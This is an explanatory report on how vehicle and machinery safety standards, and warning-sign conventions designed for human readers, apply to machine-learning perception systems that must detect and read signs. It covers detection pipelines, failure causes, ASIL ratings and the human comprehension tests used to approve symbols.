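# Safety standards for vehicles and robots that perceive by machine learning, and what they assume about warning signs

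## How a machine reads a sign, and three ways it can go wrong

Safety standards for vehicles and robots set out how manufacturers should look for dangers in a product and reduce them. Many of the best known come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. Engineers wrote the older ones for hardware that can break and software that people write line by line. Since then, makers of cars and robots have increasingly used learned components for perception (working out from sensor data what surrounds the machine). The behaviour of these components comes from training on data rather than from written rules.

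The colours, shapes and symbols of signs follow conventions meant for human readers, but machine-learning components now have to read them too. The reason a machine misses a sign matters because different standards cover different causes.

### From light to brakes

Most descriptions of automated driving break it into stages. *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (Dede, Naydenov and colleagues, 2021), a study for two European Union bodies, describes a pipeline of perception, planning and control that turns sensor data into commands to the steering and brakes. Some newer systems train one large network to do all of this, but the staged version is easier to follow.

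Suppose a driverless car approaches a STOP sign at 80 km/h on a country road. The camera lens focuses light onto an image sensor, which turns it into a grid of pixels. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the chipmaker Qualcomm that describes most of the sign-reading process, reports that a traffic sign 200 metres away may cover only 10 × 10 pixels. Stopping from 80 km/h at a moderate deceleration of 3 m/s² takes about 82 metres (the speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration), so from 200 metres the car has a little over five seconds to recognise the sign and start braking.

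The next stage is the detector, a neural network in which each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. For each candidate region of the image, it outputs a box and a score for every class of sign it can recognize. The highest-scoring class becomes the label, as in "STOP, 0.94". The score looks like a probability but is not guaranteed to be one. Engineers set a threshold, and the software discards any box that scores below it. Raising the threshold removes more false detections but also discards more real signs.

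Designs differ in how much of the task this network does. *Traffic Sign Recognition for Autonomous Driving Using Branched YOLOv2 and Geometric Features* (2026) describes a single network that both locates and classifies the sign, partly because unnecessary computation on each frame delays the result. The Qualcomm detector finds signs as objects, and later classifiers read their content.

A single frame is weak evidence, so a tracker links the boxes from successive frames into one sign. As the car approaches, the sign's image moves and grows faster and faster, and a tracker built for constant speed loses it. Lazar and colleagues therefore run two motion models in parallel. On scenes chosen to be difficult, their single-frame detector found 73% of the signs. Two standard trackers lowered that to 68% and 69%, while theirs raised it to 74% and cut the share of false boxes from 34% to 29%.

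Other sensors can support the camera. A lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, gets a strong echo from the reflective face of a sign and a weak one from its back. But Dede and colleagues point out that a lidar records no colour. It can confirm that a reflective plate stands at the roadside, but it gives little help in determining whether the plate reads STOP.

The software must then work out whether the sign applies to this car or to a side road. Lazar and colleagues use a map for this, counting a sign as relevant if it stands within 5 metres of a lane and inside an area drawn from the lane geometry. The rule wrongly discarded 11% of the relevant signs, even though the camera and detector had worked correctly. Of the signs it kept, 64% were relevant. A map that stores the positions of STOP signs could recover some of the discarded signs, but not temporary ones at roadworks.

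The detections that remain after filtering go to the planner, which treats a stop sign as a constraint (speed zero at the stop line) and computes a braking profile for the controller to carry out. Filtering continues at this stage. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving with Modular Traffic Light and Sign Recognition* (2025) describes a system in which a language model does the driving. The software deletes duplicate and very small detections, ranks STOP above all other signs, and then gives the model the text "Be mindful of stop sign!"

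### One missed stop, three causes

Now suppose that the car drives straight through.

A cracked connection in the camera can freeze the image. This is a fault, which is an abnormal condition, such as a broken circuit or a software bug, that can make a component fail. Functional safety means freedom from unreasonable risk caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems, and ISO 26262 is the standard for it in cars. Engineers can list many faults in advance and estimate how often they occur. They can also monitor for them, since a simple circuit can detect a frozen or missing image.

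A machine can also miss a sign because of a performance insufficiency, a limit of a system that works as built but not well enough for the situation. Suppose a stop sign has faded after twenty years of sun, and it is dusk. The score for STOP is 0.3, below the threshold, so the software discards the box. The fading and the dusk are triggering conditions, circumstances that turn the insufficiency into hazardous behaviour. No alarm sounds, because "no sign here" is also the correct output for an empty roadside. ISO 21448 addresses this kind of failure.

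Dusk alone may not make a system miss more signs. In the Qualcomm data, the system missed 0.36% of signs at dusk and dawn, against 0.67% by day. Lazar and colleagues found the lowest miss rate at night, and suggest that headlights make reflective signs stand out and that slower driving gives the tracker more frames. They also warn that human checkers have trouble confirming distant signs in poor light, so the low-light figures may understate the misses. The data are the company's own, and the paper describes checking labels for use in training, so the figures may reflect offline processing rather than performance on the road. Still, they suggest that darkness is not always the hardest condition for the machine, though a faded sign may have lost the reflectivity that helps at night.

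The last possibility is an adversarial alteration, a physical change that someone makes to a sign or scene so that a machine will misread it. Dede and colleagues list stickers on a STOP sign as a typical example and note that such attacks may require no access to the vehicle's internal systems. ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, covers deliberate attacks.

These causes overlap more than their labels suggest. Stickers work only because the detector has a weakness for the attacker to exploit. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, applied the hazard analysis of ISO 26262 and the threat analysis of ISO/SAE 21434 to the same camera system. Lack of robustness turned up in both, since the same sensitivity to small changes in the input produces accidents and gives attackers their opening. (Their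 risk ratings rest on their own judgement, as they acknowledge, and not on incident data.)

The boundary also depends on intent, even though the detector receives the same pixels either way. If a football fan decorates a STOP sign with no thought of cars, the stickers are a triggering condition, like mud or snow. The same stickers in the same places are a threat if an attacker put them there, and ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats.

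### Why the detector contains no definition of a STOP sign

Early sign-recognition software contained something like a definition of each sign. Programmers wrote rules about colour, shape and edges. To recognise a stop sign, for example, the software would look for a red region with eight sides and white letters. A reviewer could check each line of code against the requirement behind it. The field gave up these rules because they worked poorly when the light or viewpoint changed.

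A learned detector begins as a network full of adjustable numbers. ResNet50, a common mid-sized image network, has 25.6 million. Training consists of feeding in labelled images and altering the numbers so as to make the average error small:

minimise (1/n) × Σ loss( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

Here xᵢ is a training image, yᵢ its correct label, θ the set of adjustable numbers, f the network, n the number of images and "loss" a penalty for a wrong or low-confidence answer. The formula doesn't mention octagons. Training produces what Dede and colleagues call "implicit rules", grounded in the statistics of the data. A manufacturer can still write a requirement, for instance that the car must recognise every STOP sign from 100 metres, but nobody can identify the numbers in θ that fulfil it. In practice the training images serve as much of the specification, and they are always incomplete.

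The formula also explains why errors cluster in unfamiliar inputs. Training minimises an average over all the images, and a type of sign with twenty images in a collection of a million contributes almost nothing to it. The network can therefore keep misreading that sign while the average stays low. The formula places no direct constraint on the output for an image unlike anything in the collection, so that output is extrapolation.

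In *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect using over a million sign images in 454 categories. ResNet50 classified 92.6% of the test images correctly. Its accuracy was 83.8% on rare categories, which had fewer than 40 test images and correspondingly few training images, and 87.7% on images smaller than 30 × 30 pixels. CLIP, a network already trained on pairs of pictures and text, scored 95.3% overall, 92.9% on the rare categories and 93.1% on the small images. Broader prior training seems to reduce the problem considerably but not eliminate it. All of these tests used pictures already cropped to the sign, so they don't count signs that a detector fails to find in a street scene.

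A detector can do badly on signs from unfamiliar regions, just as it can on rare signs. Lazar and colleagues trained a detector on images from 14 European countries. Its average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects missed signs, false alarms and badly placed boxes, was 0.55 on test images from the same collection but 0.38 on Qualcomm's images from more than 60 countries. Both collections used the same sensor configuration, so Lazar and colleagues attribute the drop to the data. Further training on Qualcomm's images raised the detector's score on that collection to 0.65.

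### Who is driving, and where

The harm from a missed sign depends on whether a person is watching the road. The usual scale for driving automation is SAE J3016, from the engineering association SAE International, which runs from level 0 (no automation) to level 5 (full automation). At level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed, and at level 2 with both. Both levels are driver assistance, so the driver supervises throughout and is supposed to see the STOP sign and brake if the system misses it.

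Automated driving begins at level 3, where the car drives itself under certain conditions and the person may look away but must take over on request. These requests do little to help with a missed sign, because failing to detect a sign doesn't trigger a request. At level 4 the car needs no human driver within set conditions, as with driverless taxis, and at level 5 it needs none on any road at any time. At both levels, nobody in the car is responsible for noticing a missed sign.

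The set conditions make up the operating domain, meaning the roads, places, weather and other circumstances for which a manufacturer designs the system. A robotaxi company might limit its cars to one city, to roads below a certain speed, and to days without heavy snow. A narrow domain is one of the more effective protections against unfamiliar inputs, provided the training data cover what lies inside it. The European detector above would need a domain limited roughly to its 14 countries. Faded signs are harder to exclude this way because they can stand on any street within the domain.

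A manufacturer can write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a car is acceptably safe inside its domain. The top claim might be that the car stops at the STOP signs of one particular city. Narrower claims support it, and each rules out one way it could be false. These might be that monitors catch a dead camera in time, that the detector finds worn signs often enough, and that the map covers the junctions where the camera has a poor view. Each narrower claim needs evidence, such as a laboratory test or a record of drives.

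Although the structure is easy to draw, getting the evidence is hard. If a car passes 3,000 STOP signs without missing one, we can say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than about one in 1,000, but only if the 3,000 were a fair sample of the domain. Anyone reading a safety case for a learned component should probably spend most of their time checking whether the sample was fair.

### Standards, regulations and approval

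Standards are voluntary. Committees of experts, many from industry, draft them, and they have no legal force until a contract, a court or a law gives them some. ISO sells its standards. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is 181 pages long and costs 227 Swiss francs, though the abstract is free.

A publicly available specification, or PAS, is a quicker, more provisional document that ISO can issue when industry wants guidance before the committees have agreed on a full standard. ISO 21448 began as a 54-page PAS, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), which ISO withdrew after the longer standard came out. ISO/PAS 8800, on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, is still a PAS.

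A regulation, by contrast, is legally binding. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, which writes vehicle rules that many countries apply, has issued one on cybersecurity that covers the whole life of a vehicle. Europe usually enforces such rules through type approval, in which an authority certifies that a vehicle model meets the legal requirements before the manufacturer may sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards.

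Voluntary standards can become binding. BSI, the British standards body, has described how compliance with ISO 21448 could become mandatory through type approval, which the Vehicle Certification Agency handles in the United Kingdom. BSI has a commercial interest in making this claim because it sells the British edition of the standard.

The table matches the main documents to the causes of a missed sign. The entry for ISO 21448 is based on ISO's abstract, and the entries for the other vehicle and AI documents are based mainly on the secondary account by Pavlitska and colleagues.

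| Document | Type and field | Cause of a missed sign that it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Standard, road vehicles | Faults in electronics and software |
| ISO 21448 | Standard, road vehicles | Performance insufficiencies and their triggering conditions |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Standard, road vehicles | Deliberate attacks |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | PAS, road vehicles | Errors of learned components |
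| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Technical report, all sectors | Errors of learned components in safety functions |
| UL 4600 | US standard, autonomous products | All three causes, within one safety case |
| ISO 13849 | Standard, machinery | Faults in a machine's safety functions |
| ISO 3864 and ISO 7010 | Standards, safety signs | None; they fix how signs look to people |

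## Warning-sign conventions and the human reader they assume

A warning sign has to alert strangers to a danger quickly and without a shared language. The committees that set today's sign conventions relied on things people do well, such as noticing a familiar colour from across a room or guessing a picture's meaning from its surroundings. A machine-learned component has those abilities only if it acquired them in training.

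### Colour, shape and symbol

ISO's *Graphical symbols* (2011), better known as ISO 3864-1, sets the design rules for workplace and public safety signs. According to the definitions in its free preview, a safety sign's colour and geometric shape give a general message, such as "warning", and a graphical symbol makes that message specific.

| Type of sign | Appearance | Example from ISO 7010 |
|---|---|---|
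| Prohibition | Red ring with a diagonal bar | P048, do not run |
| Mandatory action | Blue disc | M012, use handrail |
| Warning | Yellow triangle | W018, machinery may start automatically |
| Safe condition | Green square or rectangle | E007, evacuation assembly point |
| Fire equipment | Red square with a flame | F016, location of a fire blanket |

Someone who can't work out the picture inside a yellow triangle can still tell from the colour and shape to be careful. A classifier that outputs one label per sign can't do this unless its designers trained it to report colour and shape separately. But people don't always know what the colours and shapes mean. *A comparative investigation of machine learning algorithms for predicting safety signs comprehension* reports that only 14 of 20 signs reached 67% comprehension for shape and colour.

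ISO 7010 is the register of individual signs. ISO lists eleven amendments to the 2019 edition, the latest from 2026, and a 370-page fourth edition at the draft-ballot stage. A classifier with a fixed list of classes cannot identify a sign added to the register after the classifier was trained.

National practice also varies. BSI's British edition of ISO 7010:2019 adds an annex of safety signs that are not in the international standard. The American equivalent is the American National Standards Institute's *Criteria for Safety Symbols* (2011), usually called ANSI Z535.3. According to its preview, the 1998 revision discouraged surrounding shapes for most symbols because they leave less room for the picture. An American hazard symbol may therefore lack the yellow triangle that a detector trained on ISO signs has learned to associate with warnings.

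### How committees test a symbol on people

ISO's *Graphical symbols* (ISO 9186-1, 2014) sets out a method for measuring what proportion of people understand a symbol. The preview includes most of the procedure. Testers normally show one symbol per page, at least 28 mm across, and indicate where respondents would expect to see it, using a phrase such as "at an airport" or, preferably, a photograph. If the symbol belongs to a colour code, testers explain the code in the instructions beforehand. Respondents then write down what they think the symbol means and, where relevant, what they would do about it. The score is the percentage of correct answers.

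The pass mark is less settled than the research literature implies. ISO 9186-1 lets the standards committees choose both the score and the number of countries. Merks, Vaillancourt and colleagues (2022), in *Pictograms for safer medication handling by health care workers*, attribute a 66.7% pass mark to ISO 9186-1. Gungor (2023), in *Safety sign comprehension of fiberboard industry employees*, attributes 67% to ISO 3864, and *Assessment of the knowledge of graphical symbols*, a study of labels on malaria tests, traces the figure to the 1984 edition of that standard. Researchers use two-thirds as the ISO criterion, but these secondary accounts don't establish that every current ISO committee requires it.

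The American mark is higher, at 85%. *Symbol Comprehension Testing Protocol*, from the information design body IIID, cites a draft ANSI standard that also allowed at most 5% "critical confusions". This second limit matters because some wrong answers are worse than others. A 1980 report from NIST, the US measurement institute, warned that a symbol can be dangerous if people read it as the opposite of what its designer intended. According to the IIID protocol, some messages are very unlikely to reach 85%.

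Sample sizes are small by the standards of machine learning. The malaria study's target was 50 to 100 people in each setting, in line with earlier work on symbols. The normal minimum in ANSI Z535.3 is 50, with a table of equivalent scores for smaller groups. If 43 of 50 people answer correctly, the symbol passes with 86%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 93%.

People can understand signs already in use much less well than the pass marks suggest. Gungor tested 139 workers at a Turkish fibreboard plant on 22 ISO 7010 signs. The average score was 66.6%, with prohibition signs at 86.8% and warning signs at 53.2%. Only 40.9% recognised "machinery may start automatically", a sign well suited to the entrance to a robot's work area, while 35% took it for a biological hazard. Of the workers tested, 83.5% had received workplace training on signs. The test was multiple choice with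 four options, so guessing would have scored about 25%. ANSI discouraged that format in 1998 and, according to In Compliance Magazine's *ANSI Z535.3*, eliminated it in 2022.

People learn a symbol quickly once someone explains it. Merks and colleagues showed nine medication symbols to 66 Polish nursing students, who guessed 78.3% of the meanings correctly. The researchers then explained the symbols, and four weeks later the same students got 99.5% right. Correct answers for the hardest symbol rose from 31.8% to 95.5%. By contrast, a learned detector usually needs many labelled images to recognise a new sign.

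ResNet50's 92.6% on cropped road signs would clear both human pass marks, but a human comprehension score describes a group of people who differ from one another. If one worker misreads a sign, a colleague may read it correctly and shout a warning. Copies of the same network tend to fail on the same sign in the same conditions, so a fleet of robots lacks much of that protection.

### Why the sign comes last

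ISO 12100, the general machinery safety standard, ranks protective measures in an order that engineers usually call the three-step method. The designer first removes or reduces the hazard through the design itself, for example by limiting the force of a robot arm. If a significant risk remains, the designer adds safeguards, such as a fence with a gate that stops the machine when someone opens it. Information for use comes last and includes manuals, warning lights and signs. It addresses the remaining risk, and designers may not use it as a substitute for the other measures.

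This order makes sense because a fence protects even a worker who is distracted or can't read the symbols, while a sign works only if the worker sees it, understands it and complies. The Turkish results suggest that people often don't understand the signs. ISO 3864-1 also states in its introduction that safety signs do not replace proper work methods, instructions or training.

Machine reading can upset the order without anyone intending it. Suppose a factory robot slows down at a doorway only because its camera has recognised a sign warning of forklift trucks. The safety of people beyond the door now depends partly on that sign, which makes it more like a safeguard than information. Whoever put it up probably never estimated how often a stack of pallets would hide it. The robot's designer would have to make that estimate or provide another way of slowing the robot.

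### Road signs and the drivers they address

Treaties and national laws govern road signalling, which neither ISO 3864-1 nor ISO 7010 covers. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals, a United Nations treaty, gives each class of sign characteristic shapes and colours, and favours symbols over words. Countries can choose between a triangle with a red border and a yellow diamond for danger warnings, and between a red octagon and a disc with a red border for stop signs. They may also modify a symbol if they preserve its essential characteristics. The United States and Japan are outside the convention. The United States uses yellow diamonds for warnings, and Japan uses a red inverted triangle for stop.

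These differences were manageable when drivers mostly stayed in one country or learned a few foreign signs before a trip. A carmaker that sells one system in many countries needs it to handle all these differences. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), on systems that warn drivers about speeding or limit the car's speed, includes a catalogue of each member state's speed-limit signs, with their national and regional variants. Approval authorities base their tests on this catalogue.

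American practice follows the *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices*, whose 11th edition the Federal Highway Administration published in December 2023. According to the manual's basic principles, a sign or signal should fulfil a need, command attention, convey a clear and simple meaning, command respect from road users and give them enough time to respond. Respect is hard to apply to a neural network, but the other criteria carry over fairly well once an engineer restates them in terms of pixels and milliseconds.

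Part 5 of the new edition covers automated vehicles, which would still share the same signs with drivers. It mostly advises road agencies on making existing signs and markings easier for machines to detect, through uniform use, less clutter and good maintenance. It also covers the refresh rate of LED signs, because a camera can take its picture while the lamps are dark, even though a person sees a steady light.

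At night, both depend on retroreflection, in which the surface of a sign sends light back towards its source. For white-on-red signs such as STOP, the American manual sets a minimum of 35 candelas per lux per square metre for white and 7 for red. White must also reflect at least three times as much as red, so that the letters stand out. A windscreen camera sits close to the driver's eyes and gets much the same benefit from the headlights, but an indoor robot without a lamp gets no benefit from retroreflection.

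Road agencies must have a method for keeping signs above these minimums. They can measure the signs with an instrument, replace them after a set number of years, or send a trained inspector to look at them from a moving vehicle at night. The night inspection directly tests whether a person can see the sign. It provides little evidence about whether a camera can, although a sign the inspector rejects is probably bad for both.

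Placement rules are also based on drivers' needs. Under the Vienna Convention, signs must stand where the drivers concerned can recognise them easily and in time. American guidance published by the National Academies sets a sign's position by the distance a driver needs to take in the information. It recommends testing new designs, and existing signs put to new uses, on a representative group of drivers.

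### The same sign through a camera

Designers of workplace signs use a simple rule to relate size to viewing distance. ISO 3864-1 defines the distance factor z as the observation distance l divided by the sign height h, so that

l = z × h

The annex on viewing distances is informative, meaning it is not mandatory. Viking Signs' *Size Guide*, a supplier's page, explains that the distance factor (viewing distance divided by sign height) depends on how the sign is lit. EN 1838, the European standard for emergency lighting, uses a factor of 100 for escape signs lit from outside and 200 for signs lit from within. With a factor of 100, a sign 0.15 m tall should be readable at 15 m.

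A camera's view of the same sign depends on its focal length f, which engineers often express in pixels. In a simple camera model, the height of the sign in the image is

p = f × h / l

For an assumed focal length of 1,200 pixels, this gives 1,200 × 0.15 / 15 = 12 pixels. (An image 1,920 pixels wide that covers about 77 degrees would have roughly this focal length.) Substituting l = z × h gives p = f / z, which doesn't depend on the sign's height. People can read a larger sign from further away, but at that greater maximum distance it is still only 12 pixels high in the camera image. With z = 200, it is 6 pixels high.

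A person with normal eyesight can resolve details about one arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree) across. The 0.15 m sign spans about 34 arcminutes at 15 m, so the person can distinguish nearly three times as many details over the sign's height as the camera has pixels covering it. A focal length of about 3,400 pixels would give the camera one pixel per arcminute, but it would narrow the view of the same 1,920-pixel image from 77 degrees to about 31, and the robot might no longer see the sign beside the door.

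The comprehension test uses much larger images. A 28 mm symbol at the 400 to 700 mm viewing distance in ISO 9186-1 would be 48 to 84 pixels tall on the assumed camera. The test therefore measures whether people understand a symbol they can already see clearly. ISO (2008) describes a companion method, part 2 of ISO 9186, that checks whether people can identify the elements of a symbol when it looks small. This is closer to what the camera has to do. Designers can use this method where they see a need.

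Road signs give a similar result. The American manual allows 30 feet of reading distance for each inch of letter height, a ratio of 360 to 1. A common STOP sign is 30 inches across with 10-inch letters, so a driver should be able to read it from 300 feet (91 metres). At that distance, the sign is 10 pixels wide in the assumed camera's image, and its letters are about 3 pixels tall. The octagon and the red colour may still be enough to identify it. A text panel under a speed-limit sign would probably be unreadable, and it has no distinctive shape to identify it by.

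Detection can still be possible at twelve pixels, and a slow robot can wait for a better view. At 6 metres, the 0.15 m sign reaches 30 pixels, the size below which ResNet50 did worse. A robot travelling at 1.5 m/s then has four seconds before it reaches the sign. This may be plenty of time to stop, but the distance in a sign supplier's table does not indicate when a robot can begin to react.

### What the conventions expect of the reader

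Several assumptions about the reader run through these documents, and the texts support some of them better than others.

The easiest assumption to confirm is that the reader is human. ISO 3864-1 defines the safe observation distance as the distance at which "a person" can identify the sign and still follow its message. ISO 3864-3, *Graphical symbols* (2024), requires designers to define the target group's skill and ability to understand the information. A designer could perhaps name robots as a target group, but the comprehension test would be little help because its forms record the respondent's age group, sex and education.

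The evidence that the reader uses context is almost as direct. ISO 9186-1 requires testers to supply context, and ANSI encourages them to because testing a symbol without it is unfair. A cropped picture of a sign has lost most of its context. A system that sees the whole scene has that context but may not have been trained to use it.

NIST listed continued effectiveness under "visual degradation" among the potential advantages of symbols over words, drawing mainly on highway research. But ISO 9186-1 calls for clear, accurately reproduced images, so a symbol can pass without being tested dirty. People can understand a sign with a few stickers on it, but the ISO test does not measure this ability. ANSI Z535.3, as quoted in In Compliance Magazine, tells users to pay attention to dirt, degradation and light, which leaves legibility partly to whoever maintains the sign.

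The conventions contain much less about whether the reader can doubt an absurd sign. A driver who sees a 130 km/h limit outside a school will suspect a mistake or a prank. The European speed-assistance regulation acknowledges that signs may be missing, vandalised, manipulated or in the wrong place, and so keeps the driver responsible at all times. The Commission also wants a numerical speed-limit sign on the road to take precedence over any other information in the vehicle, including the map. This makes sense at roadworks, where the map is likely to be out of date, but it also means that the system should give a false sign precedence over a correct map and leave the driver to notice the error. A vehicle without a driver would therefore lack the regulation's main protection against manipulated signs.

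A warning sign can still give some protection to people who misread it. In Gungor's study, 73.2% of the workers read the skull and crossbones for toxic material as "danger of death", possibly because Turkish electrical panels long carried the symbol with those words. Gungor notes that a formally incorrect answer may still convey a hazard, and anyone who believed this one would presumably keep away. An engineer can build similar caution into a machine by having it slow down for any warning sign it cannot identify, though it will sometimes slow down unnecessarily.

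The last assumption is that whoever put up the sign was entitled to do so. On roads, the law supports this assumption. The American manual reserves traffic signs for public authorities or people acting with their permission, and countries in the Vienna Convention agree to ban lookalike signs and the attachment of unrelated objects to real ones. In a workplace, the reader relies on the employer's control of the site. The sign itself doesn't show who put it up. ISO shows all its registered safety signs online, and the ISO 7010 artwork is available for people to scale and reproduce. A correct copy has the same colours, shape and symbol whether a safety manager or a prankster printed it, so a robot cannot tell the two apart just by recognising signs better.

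### Marks and messages for machines

The contents of ISO 3864-1 include clauses on supplementary signs, combination signs and safety markings, but none on a machine-readable code. Many warehouse robots already find their position from printed square codes. A similar code on a safety sign could identify the hazard and include checks for reading errors, but it would still need to span enough pixels in the camera image, and dirt could still cover it.

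In 2017 the manufacturer 3M and Michigan's transport department tried roadwork signs with codes that infrared cameras could read and drivers would not notice. Another approach sends the sign's content by radio. ISO 14823 assigns codes to road-sign pictograms, and ISO/TS 19321 defines a message for delivering sign information to vehicles. The European speed-assistance regulation allows a system to get the speed limit from signs, infrastructure signals or electronic maps.

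A radio message works in fog and can carry a cryptographic signature that lets the receiver check who sent it. Road agencies would have to keep the message consistent with the metal sign, since human drivers will still read the sign. For now, the Commission's regulation focuses more on the visible sign. It encourages member states to place speed-limit signs correctly and mark where each speed zone starts and ends, so that cars can read them more reliably.

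## Functional safety in cars: ISO 26262 and the assumption that danger comes from faults

ISO 26262 first appeared in 2011 as an adaptation of IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, and the current edition dates from 2018. According to the free preview of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018), the standard addresses hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic (E/E) systems and "does not address the nominal performance of E/E systems". Nominal performance is how well a system works when nothing in it has failed. The standard therefore covers the frozen camera image from the earlier example but not the faded sign that the system missed.

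Carmakers still apply ISO 26262 to vehicles with learned perception, because those vehicles can also break in all the older ways.

### From the item to the safety goal

Work begins with the item definition. An item is a system, or a combination of systems, that implements a function of the whole vehicle. For the driverless car in the earlier example, it could be everything between the camera and the brakes that makes the car stop at STOP signs. The engineers write down what the item does, under which conditions, and where it connects to other systems. Ward (2024) notes in *Developments in ISO 26262*, a presentation from the engineering firm HORIBA MIRA, that the standard developed around self-contained systems such as braking and steering. Central computers now run many functions at once, so it is less obvious where one item ends.

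Next, in the hazard analysis and risk assessment, the team lists ways the function could malfunction, such as not braking, braking too late or braking where there is no sign. It then pairs each malfunction with driving situations, since sudden braking may be harmless on an empty street but dangerous on a busy motorway. The team rates each pair for severity (how bad the injuries could be), exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (how likely the people involved are to avoid the harm). ISO sells the rating tables, so the scales below come from secondary accounts.

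| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Practically never | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very rare | At least 99% of people can avoid the harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Under 1% of driving time | 90% to 99% can |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or death | 1% to 10% of driving time | Fewer than 90% can |
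| 4 | (no such class) | Over 10% of driving time, or on almost every drive | (no such class) |

A zero in any column means that the hazard gets no ASIL. For the other 36 combinations the standard has a lookup table, which engineers can reproduce by adding the class numbers:

S + E + C = 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and 6 or less gives QM

QM stands for quality management and means that a normal, well-run development process is enough. Only one combination adds up to 10.

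A driverless car running a STOP sign is a hazard in the highest class for severity, exposure and controllability. A side-on collision at 80 km/h can kill (S3), and the car meets junctions on almost every drive (E4). Nobody in the car can brake, and a driver on the crossing road has little time to react (C3). The hazard gets ASIL D because 3 + 4 + 3 = 10.

Now suppose the same camera and network are in a car with a human driver and only show the speed limit on the dashboard. The display reads 80 in a 50 zone. S3 and E4 can stay the same, because a crash at the higher speed could still be fatal and speed limits apply on every drive. But the driver can see the street and ignore the display. A team that judges this controllable in general (C0) assigns no ASIL, and ordinary quality management is enough. A more cautious team might choose C1, which gives 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, or ASIL B. If it also argued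 that the extra speed would rarely make a crash fatal (S2), the result would be ASIL A.

With severity and exposure held constant, the attentive driver alone accounts for the difference between the strictest grade and no grade. The driver acts as a safety mechanism that the manufacturer doesn't have to build. Removing the driver raises the requirements on the same camera's electronics to the maximum. Pavlitska and colleagues made the same kind of judgement in their joint safety and security analysis, assigning C3 where a vehicle has no driver to fall back on and C2 where a driver might regain control.

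These ratings depend on the assumption that the driver is watching. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, warned that drivers who trust an assistance system may stop monitoring it and gradually lose the skill to step in. That can cause harm without any malfunction or obvious misuse, so they recommended a broader definition of hazard. Driver inattention also makes controllability hard to rate for a level 2 car that brakes automatically for STOP signs. A C2 rating would give ASIL C, but if more than a tenth of drivers have stopped looking for signs, the rating should be C3, which gives ASIL D.

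The team then writes a safety goal for each hazard that has an ASIL. Here the goal might be "the car does not pass a STOP sign without stopping", at ASIL D. Every requirement that engineers derive from the goal inherits its ASIL. If one network feeds both the dashboard and the brakes, it gets the ASIL assigned to braking.

*Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker and colleagues, 2018) is a free worked example of this stage. It follows the standard's concept phase and derives safety requirements for a generic system that keeps a car in its lane. The work was done for the US road safety agency NHTSA.

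### Requirements and the tests that answer them

A safety goal is too general to build from, so engineers refine it. A functional requirement might be that the car detects the loss of the camera image and brakes to a halt. A technical requirement could then specify that the camera numbers each frame and the computer starts braking if the number fails to advance for three frames. At 30 frames per second, detection takes a tenth of a second, during which a car at 80 km/h travels 2.2 metres. Further requirements assign the numbering to the camera's electronics and the check to a particular piece of software.

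Engineers usually draw the process as a V. On the left side, going down, they refine requirements into an architecture and then into individual units of hardware and software. On the right side, going up, they test the units, the integrated system and finally the whole vehicle, each against the requirements at the same height on the left. A reviewer should be able to trace any line of safety-related code back to a hazard, and to find the test that covers a given hazard.

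Ward divides the root causes of malfunctions into random hardware faults and systematic defects. A solder joint that cracks after six years is a random fault. A programming error is systematic, because it was there from the start and affects every car with that software. ISO 26262 handles random faults quantitatively and systematic defects mainly by prescribing methods of work.

### The hardware targets

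The targets for random faults get stricter as the ASIL rises. The single-point fault metric is the share of the hardware's failure rate that cannot violate the safety goal through one undetected fault. The latent fault metric covers faults, such as a dead monitor, that have no effect by themselves but go unnoticed until a second fault occurs. The last target is a rate of dangerous failures per hour. *Hardware Development per ISO 26262 Part 5*, an online guide, gives the latent fault targets, and *Measuring ISO 26262 Metrics of Analog Circuitry in ICs* gives the hourly rate for ASIL D. The other figures also come from secondary sources.

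| ASIL | Single-point fault metric | Latent fault metric | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No target | No target | No target |
| B | At least 90% | At least 60% | Below 10⁻⁷ |
| C | At least 97% | At least 80% | Below 10⁻⁷ |
| D | At least 99% | At least 90% | Below 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose the camera and its processor together have 400 failures per billion hours, any of which would make the car miss a STOP sign. A monitor detects 99% of these, leaving 4 undetected. The monitor's own hardware adds 100 failures per billion hours, for a total of 500.

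single-point fault metric = 1 − 4/500 = 99.2%

latent fault metric = 1 − 100/(500 − 4) = 79.8%

The design meets the first target for ASIL D but misses the second, because nobody would notice a failed monitor until the camera failed too. If the monitor tests itself whenever the car starts and finds 70 of its 100 faults, the latent fault metric becomes 1 − 30/496, or 94%. The total dangerous failure rate is below 10⁻⁸ per hour, at 4 per billion hours plus a small amount for double faults.

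The hourly target counts only random hardware failures, so it excludes misread signs. If a sign-recognition network had to meet the same target of one failure per 100 million hours, and the car met ten STOP signs an hour, the network could miss only one sign in a billion. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take about three billion signs without a miss. The Qualcomm system's daytime miss rate of 0.67%, for signs of all kinds, is nearly seven million times as high as the target would allow.

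### Software methods and what they find in a network

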